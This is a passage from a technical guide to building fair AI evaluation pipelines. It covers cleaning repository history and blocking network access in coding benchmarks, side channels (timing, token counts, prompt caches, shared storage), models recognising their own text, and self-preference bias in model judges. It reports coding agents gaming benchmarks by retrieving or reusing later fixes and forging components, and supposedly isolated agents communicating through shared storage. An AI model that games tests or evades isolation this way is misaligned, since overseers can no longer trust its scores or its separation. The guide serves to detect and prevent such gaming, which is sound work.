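The order of the Git steps matters because a later commit can survive pruning if a single reference or reflog entry still points to it. Partial cleaning is a common failure. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that one test set's preparation code had cleaned Python projects but had only removed the remote from projects in other languages. This left the history of those other projects intact, and agents could use pull-request numbers in the task descriptions to work out where to look. After a proper cleaning, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

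A simpler method is to copy the current files into an empty folder and start a new history with one commit. *RepoClean* does this, and so does Cursor, which restores the original history when it scores the result. This method removes old commits, however, which real programmers use to understand bugs. For this reason, the software company Superconductor keeps all history up to the starting commit (Rajendhran, *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*).

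Even that earlier history can leak information. An audit in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which tests whether a code index helps a coding agent, found five runs in which the agent had read an old commit that changed one of the files in the fix. Removing such commits would have changed the task, so the affected runs were detected and excluded instead.

Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. In one case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with a copy of the program that was newer than the fix. The bug did not appear, so the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. The designer should install versions from before the fix.

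#### Closing the network

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the repository history and the web often lead to the same fix, so blocking one is not enough. Blocking only GitHub also leaves other copies of the code accessible. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install software, and o3 used the installer to download the newest version of a library and read its source. Cursor's restricted setup still allows access to selected package registries, which distribute such libraries. Jain calls the setup a best-effort control.

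Dan and colleagues restrict the network more strictly. They open it during setup, limit it to the model's own address while the agent works, and open it again for grading. They also switch off web tools that run outside the agent's container (the closed environment it works in), because a block on the container would not affect those tools. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project in question.

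Leftover files can also pass from the agent to the grader. When agents in the same study could not download a software component, some forged one outside the files they were submitting. Their repairs passed in the agents' containers, where the forgery was still present, but failed when the researchers applied the submitted changes to a fresh copy. A grader should therefore start from clean files and accept only the agent's declared output.

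#### Checking that the cleaning worked

A cleaning script can fail without stopping the run. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes an earlier training run that went 240 steps before its developers noticed that nobody had pruned the history. They now check that no references or remotes remain, rather than whether each command reported success.

That check is necessary but not sufficient, since commits can survive after their references are gone. *Code Isn't Memory* also checks the stored objects and cancels a run if any later commit is still reachable, which stopped 12 runs. A designer can also plant a canary in an extra commit before cleaning, note the commit's identifier and try to display the commit with Git afterwards. If Git still displays it, the cleaning has failed.

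Network access needs a separate test. A program running inside the agent's container should try to reach a code host and a package registry, and both attempts should fail. It is best to repeat all these checks on the copy actually in use, because an old copy may lack later fixes. For example, the SWE-bench files that Cursor used predated the maintainers' fix.

Finally, somebody should read the logs. Superconductor audited 339 runs on its own code and found that the agent had retrieved the solution in 49 of them. It reused the solution directly in 32 runs and relied on it without copying it in the other 17. After cleaning the history and blocking GitHub, the company reran the tests and found no reference to any later commit. The top-ranked agent fell to eighth. None of these measures removes a fix that a model memorised during training.

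### Response times, token counts and caches

Running a stage produces information besides its output, such as arrival times, which can reveal which answer came from A and which from B. The program can hold the first answer until the slower model finishes, then release both together without their arrival times. This delays the faster answer, but C has to wait for both anyway.

Token counts, which suppliers use for billing, can reveal even more. Dan and colleagues ran several models with different agent programs. For the same model and program, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so the count hints at whether an answer is right before anybody reads it. It also hints at which model wrote the answer. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task under all three programs, while Kimi K3 used 1.3 million under one and 2.6 million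 under another. These are averages, so one run would be weaker evidence, but the total for a few hundred runs could well identify the model. The insurer should keep these counts out of C's input and away from anyone grading the answers blind.

Many services stream a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text, but an observer on the network can still see the size and timing of each packet. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses the sequence of sizes and times to infer the topic of the prompt, even when the service sends several tokens together. A program can request the whole reply at once between two stages of a pipeline, because nobody is waiting to read the first words. The total size and time remain visible, although padding replies to a few standard sizes would hide most of the variation in size.

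#### Prompt caches

A model has to process every token of the prompt before it writes anything. Suppliers store the results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the first token of the reply arrive sooner. *CacheProbe* (2026) describes how an outsider could use this difference in timing to test guesses about the beginning of someone else's prompt and reconstruct it piece by piece. If the insurer's prompts all begin with the same instructions followed by the customer's record, an outsider who knows the instructions can start guessing at the record.

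The risk depends on who shares the cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024 by sending the same prompt twice and checking whether the second reply came faster. The tests detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of those, all customers shared one cache. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the findings to them, so these figures are a poor guide to current practice.

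The insurer should ask its supplier whether the cache is separate for each user, each organisation or neither, and then repeat the timing test from two accounts. *CacheProbe* examines gateways, which pass requests from many customers to other suppliers. A gateway that uses one account for all its customers could undo a supplier's separation by account. If the insurer is unsure whether the cache is separate, it can begin each customer's prompts with a different long random string, so that one customer's cached work cannot speed up another's request. The insurer loses the savings from sharing the common instructions, but can still reuse work within a single case.

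### Shared storage

Shared storage can also carry information between runs that are meant to be separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another this way.

Each run should have its own writable space, which the program deletes afterwards. Files that several stages need should be read-only, and only the program should move results from one stage to the next. To test this isolation, the designer can have one stage write a canary (a unique marker string) and search for it from another stage, including in temporary folders and caches. If a design needs shared storage, such as a common memory for agents, the designer has to limit what each stage may read and write there.

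## Testing whether a model can tell who wrote a text

After the insurer removes the names, timestamps and leftover files, judge C could still tell who wrote the answers from their wording. The insurer needs to know how much the wording reveals about the writer and whether C can use it.

### Why style identifies an author

A language model writes one token at a time, giving a probability to every token that could come next. Two models answering the same question give slightly different probabilities. Someone who knew both sets, and thought A and B equally likely to be the author, could calculate

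log odds that A wrote the text = Σ<sub>t</sub> log [ P<sub>A</sub>(token t | earlier text) / P<sub>B</sub>(token t | earlier text) ]

Suppose that when A is the author, each token adds 0.05 nats on average (a nat is 1.44 bits), so A typically gave its chosen token a probability about 5% higher than B would have. Over 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, this adds up to about 10 nats, or odds of 22,000 to 1 in favor of A.

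The 0.05 is only an illustration, and individual texts vary. If the tokens contribute small, independent amounts, the variance of the sum is about twice its mean. The sum then identifies the right author in about 99% of 200-token texts, but in 76% of 20-token texts.

A real reader seldom knows these probabilities and has to learn the differences from examples. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, where guessing would get 20%. By Fano's inequality, an answer carries at least 2.32 − 0.19 − 0.06 = 2.07 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the model that wrote it.

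The researchers then altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each version:

| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
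| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the signal is in word choice, since putting the words in random order barely lowers the classifier's accuracy. Some of it must lie elsewhere, because the classifier still works on Chinese translations, which keep none of the original words. Models also differ in what they mention and how they organise it. Summarising a text removes much of this information, but the classifier is still nearly three times as accurate as guessing.

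Asking models for a common length or format makes their texts only slightly harder to tell apart. Among four smaller models, a 100-word limit reduced accuracy in identifying the source model from 96.3% to 93.0%, and a request for plain text reduced it to 91.4%. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with eight mostly newer models. Its simpler classifier, trained on far fewer examples, identified the correct model 81% of the time. After another model had paraphrased the answers and a program had removed their opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was still 56%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The altered answers therefore still carried at least 0.77 of the 3 bits needed to identify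 one of eight models.

Accuracy also depends on the task. On outputs that had not been rewritten, a classifier tested on unfamiliar prompts was 95% accurate for arguments and advice, but only 36% accurate when the task was to rewrite a given text and 39% when it was to combine given sources. The insurer's answers must follow the record and the policy wording, so they may reveal less about their author than open-ended essays do.

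### Conflicting results on self-recognition

Nobody has trained C to identify authors, so it may miss clues that a trained classifier would find. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conflicting evidence on self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by others. Laine and colleagues (2024) found that several models could pick out their own text when a human had written the alternative, and Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found the same for GPT-4. C's task is harder because it has to tell two models apart.

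Davidson, Surkov and colleagues tested that harder task on ten models in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). Each model wrote questions meant to help it recognise its own answers. All ten models answered the questions, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. The researchers found no general ability to do so. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The models seemed to be picking the better answer, and asking them which answer they preferred gave much the same pattern.

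A year later, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of them. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82% of the time on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, less than the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

A model can score below 90% and still recognise its own texts. One that claimed all 100 of its own texts and 400 of the other 900 would score only 60%. The second task gives stronger evidence against self-recognition. When the models picked the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Between 94% and 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

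Some errors had little to do with style. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should answer "no" because claiming authorship was unwise without certainty. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released. Asking a model directly whether it wrote a text therefore also tests whether it will claim authorship and whether it can identify itself by name.

### Recognition or a guess about quality

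St. Amand and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they had asked the question in different ways. They had 21 models from seven companies answer 250 prompts in four areas: summaries, general conversation, sensitive questions and programming. Each model then tried to recognise its own answers, either in pairs or one at a time. The text appeared either in the user's message or as though the model had just written it in the conversation. The researchers showed every pair in both orders. For single texts, they gave a model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, so always answering "no" scored 50%.

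When the user's message contained a pair of texts, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about 80% of the time or more in all four areas, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B scored well below 50% in several areas, so it regularly claimed other models' work as its own. Most models did worse on single texts, which gave them nothing to compare.

Much of this apparent recognition was a guess about quality. The researchers measured each model's strength by its Arena rating, which comes from people voting between pairs of answers. The rating gap between the judge and the other author explained 23 to 34% of the variation in accuracy (R²), after allowing for differences between judges and areas. For pairs in the user's message, every 100 rating points in the judge's favour added about 15 percentage points to accuracy.

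The researchers also asked the models which answer was better, using nearly the same prompt. Across models, how often a model preferred its own answer in a pair closely tracked how often it recognised its own answer, with R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the area. For single texts, R² varied much more, from 0.04 to 0.75. The close match for pairs may arise because models claim the text they prefer as their own, or because they prefer text they recognise as theirs.

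The researchers estimated how well each model would do against an author with the same rating, to separate recognition from strength. The counts below treat a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two models.

| How the model saw the text | Average accuracy at equal rating | Judges above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, in the user's message | 59.9% | 21 of 23 |
| Single text, in the user's message | 54.0% | 19 of 23 |
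| Pair, as the model's own turns | 59.8% | 12 of 12 |
| Single text, as the model's own turn | 51.6% | 8 of 12 |

Most models therefore seem to have some ability to recognise their own text, though usually not much. For pairs in the user's message, which is how C receives its answers, estimates ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B. A model's score could change considerably between arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75% on pairs to 51% on single texts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 54% to 69% when the pairs appeared as its own turns.

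However, equal ratings do not guarantee equal quality. A rating averages over many kinds of question, and a model may be better at summaries than its rating suggests. The researchers also did not control for length or correctness. When they looked only at pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, some models still scored above chance, but few pairs remained, and a larger share of them came from the same company.

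#### Training a judge to recognise text

The same team trained three smaller models to recognise their own text in one arrangement or area, then tested them in others. Recognition usually improved there too, but it improved less on programming and sometimes got worse. The models also became more likely to prefer their own text, by a median of 25 percentage points for pairs, even though the team had not trained them to judge quality.

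To see whether this affected rankings, the researchers used the trained models as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Each judge ranked its own base model's answers alongside every other model's. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. But Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training.

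Training a model to claim another model's text as its own shifted its preference toward that text. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's answers, it ranked them 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim GPT-OSS 120B's answers, ranked those 0.33 places higher.

These results suggest that recognition can cause preference, which the earlier correlation could not establish. But a model rewarded for choosing Qwen's style in one kind of comparison may simply keep choosing it in another, without recognising which text is its own. The shifts were largest when the training task most resembled judging, which fits this simpler explanation. Either way, fine-tuning C could change whose answers it favours.

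### What the newest models can identify

The models in these studies are now old. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) gave newer models a single text with no list of candidates and no web access. Each of 34 models from 11 companies had written 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least about 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

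The judges were much worse at naming the exact model. Fable 5.2 was right for 10.7% of all texts, and for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. Fable 5.2 identified the company for 35% of texts from the other eight companies, and Opus 5.5 for 20%. All three judges mistook at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

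If A and C are both Claude models and B comes from OpenAI, the insurer should therefore assume that a current C can tell the answers apart. If A and B both come from Anthropic, the evidence is much more reassuring. Not every new model can tell which company wrote a text. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right company for only 59% of the texts from the three large companies and mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, much like the models Bai and colleagues tested.

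In their explanations, the models often cited small habits of punctuation. They associated GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the last "and" in a list, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around dashes. They also cited content, such as GPT's tendency to point out gaps in the evidence and Gemini's tendency to invent sources in news articles.

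#### Human authors

Some pipelines have to hide a human author's identity, for instance when a model ranks job applications or peer reviews. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 read unpublished 150-word passages by the journalist Kelsey Piper and named her every time.

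The risk that a model will identify a writer depends mainly on how much that person has published. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to rate how familiar it was with each author's name. It identified fewer than 2% of the texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, compared with 78% of public reviews by people it rated as very familiar. A model probably couldn't identify the staff who write the insurer's reference answers unless they also write a popular blog.

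### Signs inside the model

A model may also react to its own text without being asked about it. One sign is lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty about the next token. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own. In a wider comparison, the effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion.

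The effect comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since the version of Llama 3.1 70B without that training did not show it. These nats measure the reader's uncertainty, so they cannot replace the earlier calculation's 0.05, which measures how much two authors differ.

This kind of recognition seems to be separate from what a model reports. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether somebody else had written the beginning of its reply. The model compared the reply with the topic it had settled on while reading the question. Changing its internal signals for surprise and entropy did not change its verdict, but changing the rest of the relevant signals reversed it. Even if C fails to identify A's answer when asked, it may still read that answer differently.

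*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that some Claude models similarly compare text with their earlier intentions. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word in Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity, it accepted the word as intended. This ability is highly unreliable, but it is a reason to test text in the model's own turn separately from text quoted in a user's message.

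Recognition can also depend on whether the model sees the prompt. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared short news summaries by four small models with summaries by journalists. The first test used only how predictable each summary was to the model. When the model could also see the article and instructions, this measure ranked a model's summary above a journalist's at least 97% of the time. Without them, the figure was 32 to 52%. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity was at least 98% accurate either way. Because people wrote all the other summaries, the classifier may have learned to detect machine text in general rather than the model's own.

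### A test for one's own pipeline

Published scores are a poor guide to a particular pipeline, because they depend so heavily on the models, the task and the way the text appears. Suppose C is the same model as A. The insurer can test it as follows:

1. Collect about 780 questions with an answer from A and an answer from B, in the form in which C would receive them. This is enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in either direction.
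2. Search the answers for model names, refusals and stock openings. Davidson and colleagues found that high scores often came from refusals, preambles or unusual formatting, which are easier to fix than style.
3. Have people, or judges from companies unrelated to A and B, decide which answer in each pair is better.
4. Give C its normal instructions, question and summary, with both answers in their usual position. Change only the final request, asking C which answer it wrote and requiring a choice.
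5. Repeat every pair in the opposite order and average the two results. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores 50%. The two orders count as one item in the sample.
6. Calculate accuracy separately for pairs in which A's answer was better and pairs in which it was worse, then average the two figures.

The last step removes most of the effect of quality by averaging C's accuracy on the pairs where A's answer was better with its accuracy on the rest. Suppose A's answer was better in 624 of the 780 pairs, and C identifies it in 85% of those but in only 31% of the other 156. The overall accuracy is 74%, but the average of the two figures is 58%. A judge that relied only on quality would average 50%, because it would be right in one group as often as it was wrong in the other. C therefore recognises some of A's answers, but its margin over 50% is 8 points rather than 24. The standard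 error of the average is about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This correction assumes that C and the raters agree about quality. To check, the insurer can ask C in a separate run which answer is better. If C prefers A's answers much more often than the raters do, some of the 8 points may reflect that preference. But C may prefer A's answers because it recognises them, so the insurer cannot simply subtract those points.

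The insurer should also ask C which company's model wrote each answer, because a model may recognise the style of its family without knowing its own version. C's reasoning setting should be the same as in normal use. If the insurer is considering replacing B, it can include answers from the replacement and from an older model in A's family.

Finally, the insurer should run its authorship probe on the same pairs. If the probe is right 95% of the time and C only 52%, C is either missing the clues or not reporting them. The insurer should repeat the whole test whenever it replaces or fine-tunes C.

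## Keeping authorship from biasing a model judge

Whether a judge recognises its own text does not determine whether it ranks that text fairly. If judge C favours A's answers, the insurer has to find out why, because hiding the author will not help if C and A misread the policy in the same way.

### The case for recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to another author's, both unlabelled, and asked it to pick the better one in one run and its own in another. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave its own summary.

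GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did much worse at identifying theirs. GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries, with an average probability of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time, and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. This suggests quality explained only part of GPT-4's preference, though its figures also include comparisons with human-written summaries.

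To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers trained the two weaker models to recognise their own summaries. After GPT-3.5 trained on 500 XSUM articles, its recognition score on new ones rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. Training on CNN/DailyMail also raised its XSUM scores, to 0.76 and 0.79. Llama 2's results were less consistent, and training on XSUM slightly lowered both of its scores on that dataset.

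As controls, the researchers trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Recognition and preference still moved together, which they took as support for the link. But these fine-tuning results, like St. Amand and colleagues' training results, are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a model may keep making the choice it has learned, whatever the question. After GPT-3.5 learned to choose the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, its recognition score on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.17 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.19.

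Swapping the authors' names is a more direct test. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.73 under the correct labels and 0.32 when the labels were swapped. GPT-3.5's figure fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's barely changed on either dataset. A stated author can therefore change a verdict, but this does not show that a model identifies the author when there is no label.

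### What a 65% preference can mean

The founding study had no reliable record of which summary in each pair was better. Without one, how often a judge picks its own answer is weak evidence of bias. In this invented example, each judge sees 100 pairs and picks its own answer in 65.

| Judge | Pairs in which its own answer is better | Picks its own when better | Picks its own when worse |
|---|---|---|---|
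| Accurate | 65 | 65 of 65 | 0 of 35 |
| Biased | 50 | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Unreliable but even-handed | 80 | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 |

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pair:

bias = P(picks its own | its own is better) − P(picks the rival | the rival is better)

The biased judge scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the other two score zero. Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, which gives a bias of 0.52.

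The clinical experiment by Ansari and colleagues shows that a judge's win rate for its own answers can be a misleading measure of its bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but the other judges also ranked Opus 5 first overall. It placed its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did, a fairly ordinary bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of their rivals, but still placed them 0.32 positions higher than the other judges did.

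### Wrong answers and familiar text

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on maths, general knowledge and programming questions with answers that a program could check. They looked at pairs of answers, one from the judge and one from another model, in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. A strong judge's preference for its own answers can thus be mostly justified and still be harmful on the questions it gets wrong.

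Even the 86% may have little to do with authorship. A model that cannot solve a problem will often fail to spot a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The biased judge in the table picked its own answer in 20 of the 50 pairs where it was worse. If it also picked another model's equally bad answer in 18 of them, authorship would account for only two of the 20 picks.

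Applied to the experiments of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Results varied widely between judges. Some favoured their own wrong answers less than other models', while Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own by about 20 percentage points on maths and general knowledge, based on only 20 and 50 wrong answers respectively. On the founding study's summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models', by 18 points on CNN/DailyMail and 23 on XSUM. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another model judge.

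Familiarity is another possible cause. Wataoka and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive token likely:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(token t | earlier text) )

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the older open models in the study favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written the answer. This suggests that a judge can favour its own style without identifying it as its own. The researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias.

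Familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with others' at similar perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming but only 1.03 for health questions. It rose to 1.88 for programming outputs that judges identified as their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising an answer and preferring it when the judge's own answer was wrong, though this does not show which causes the other.

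The results suggest that much of the measured self-preference is ordinary error by the judge, and that the rest comes from familiarity and recognition in proportions that vary with the task. Most of the controlled experiments used models that are now old. Ansari and colleagues tested newer ones but could not separate self-preference from shared medical opinions.

### Telling the judge who wrote what

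An experiment on authorship labels has to separate the effect of a judge believing it wrote a text from the effect of the named model's reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier test by Saraf and colleagues (2025), in which three commercial judges scored blog posts higher when they were labelled with the name Claude and lower when they were labelled with the name Gemini. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to undervalue itself, but both may have been responding to the names' reputations.

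Chae and colleagues labelled each set of story ideas either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Ideas with the first label scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than ideas with the second. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Compared with scores given without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored work labelled as its own higher, GPT-5.5 scored work labelled as another model's lower, and six judges did both.

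The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, after a model outside the panel had rewritten them all in one style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. As with the story ideas, true authorship made no measurable difference. The researchers had chosen pairs to which the judge gave similar scores without labels, so this result does not show that the rewriting removed self-preference.

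For the insurer, a sentence such as "review your draft" can do more harm than a model name because it presents A's answer as C's work. If C is the same model as A, the program should also avoid placing A's answer in C's turn of the conversation, which has the same effect.

### Judges that favour their own students

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards a student model trained on data from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against one another.

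The preference leakage score compares the win rate each judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates both judges give that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the mean of this excess and Gemini's excess for its own student.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both, so the effect is not universal. The researchers then varied the relation between judge and teacher, using Mistral students:

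| Relation between judge and teacher | Preference leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers, and the student on answers to new prompts | 22.3% |
| The same, but with the original prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

Leakage grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the related teacher, and there was no safe threshold. Leakage was only 5.2% when the teachers ranked pairs of answers for training instead of writing the answers.

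When asked to identify their own students' text, the judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. A small trained classifier, however, correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' text therefore carried traces of their teachers, and the judges may have rewarded those traces without recognising them. This fits the familiarity explanation better than the recognition explanation.

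In the insurer's pipeline, student D learns from the winning answers. If C is the same model as A and picks mostly A's answers, D will write more like A, and C will then tend to overrate D. A judge unrelated to A or B, rather than C, should therefore decide whether D is good enough to replace them.

### What the remedies achieve

The figures below come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. "Error bias" is the measure from the worked example, in percentage points. Here it is applied to GPT-4 judging student models trained on answers from its own model family, with human ratings as the standard.

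| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove model names | Bias of 1.24 positions without names, 1.15 with them | Almost free, but leaves style | Ansari and colleagues |
| Replace two words with synonyms | Accuracy up 3 to 7 points for four judges when their own answer was wrong | Overall accuracy changed by −2.8 to +5.4 points across nine judges | Mahbub and Feng |
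| Have an outside model remove style | Preference leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of teachers, 18.8% to 14.6% for another | May change the quality of the answers | Li and colleagues |
| Paraphrase the answers | Error bias from 17.8 to 18.7 | May change the quality of the answers | Li and colleagues |
| Reason before the verdict | Error bias from 17.8 to 15.6 | More tokens; results vary by model | Li and colleagues |
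| Correct scores using held-out examples | Error bias from 17.8 to 7.3 | Needs a separate set of examples | Li and colleagues |

Synonym replacement has a small effect. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model replace two words in the judge's answer to a reading-comprehension question, and human raters saw no difference in quality. When GPT-OSS 20B's own answer was wrong, the change raised how often it picked the correct rival from 28.3% to 31.4%, so it still got most of these pairs wrong. The researchers edited only the judge's answer. The insurer should make the same kind of edit to both answers, which the researchers did not test.

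#### Paraphrasing and quality

It is safer to have one outside model rewrite both answers with the same instructions than to have the judge rewrite its rival's answer. Mahbub and Feng had the judge do the rewriting, expecting that two answers in the same style would be harder to tell apart. Instead, the judge recognised its own answer more often and favoured that answer more when it was wrong, so making texts more alike does not guarantee better verdicts. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, removing style with an outside model nearly halved the leakage for one pair of teachers and reduced it by less for another. For a third pair, which had little leakage to begin with, it rose from 2.3% to 3.3%.

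Paraphrasing can also change what C is supposed to judge. If the paraphraser clarifies a muddled explanation from A, A gets credit for the paraphraser's work. If B writes that the customer "may" appeal within 30 days and the paraphrase says "must", B loses marks for the paraphraser's error. Clarity and tone are part of a customer letter's quality, so no rewrite can remove all of an author's style without affecting quality. The insurer could use the paraphrases to judge accuracy and the originals to judge clarity. It should also have people compare a sample of originals and paraphrases to check whether paraphrasing changes which answer is better.

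Even a perfect paraphrase leaves the author's opinions in place, because removing them would mean removing the answer. Suppose A and C are the same model and both wrongly conclude that the policy excludes root canal treatment. C will prefer A's answer in any wording, because it reaches the same conclusion. Mahbub and Feng separated opinion from style by swapping the reasoning given for the judge's chosen option with the reasoning given for its rival's option. The three stronger models more often switched to the rival's correct option when it came with their own reasoning. Style therefore affected the verdict, but when style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge could still choose the one that matched its own opinion.

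#### Unrelated judges and panels

A judge from another family addresses both problems, since it has a different style and may have different beliefs. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. A judge from a different company may therefore still be biased, so the insurer should ask whether it was trained on A's or B's answers and test it on pairs that people have rated.

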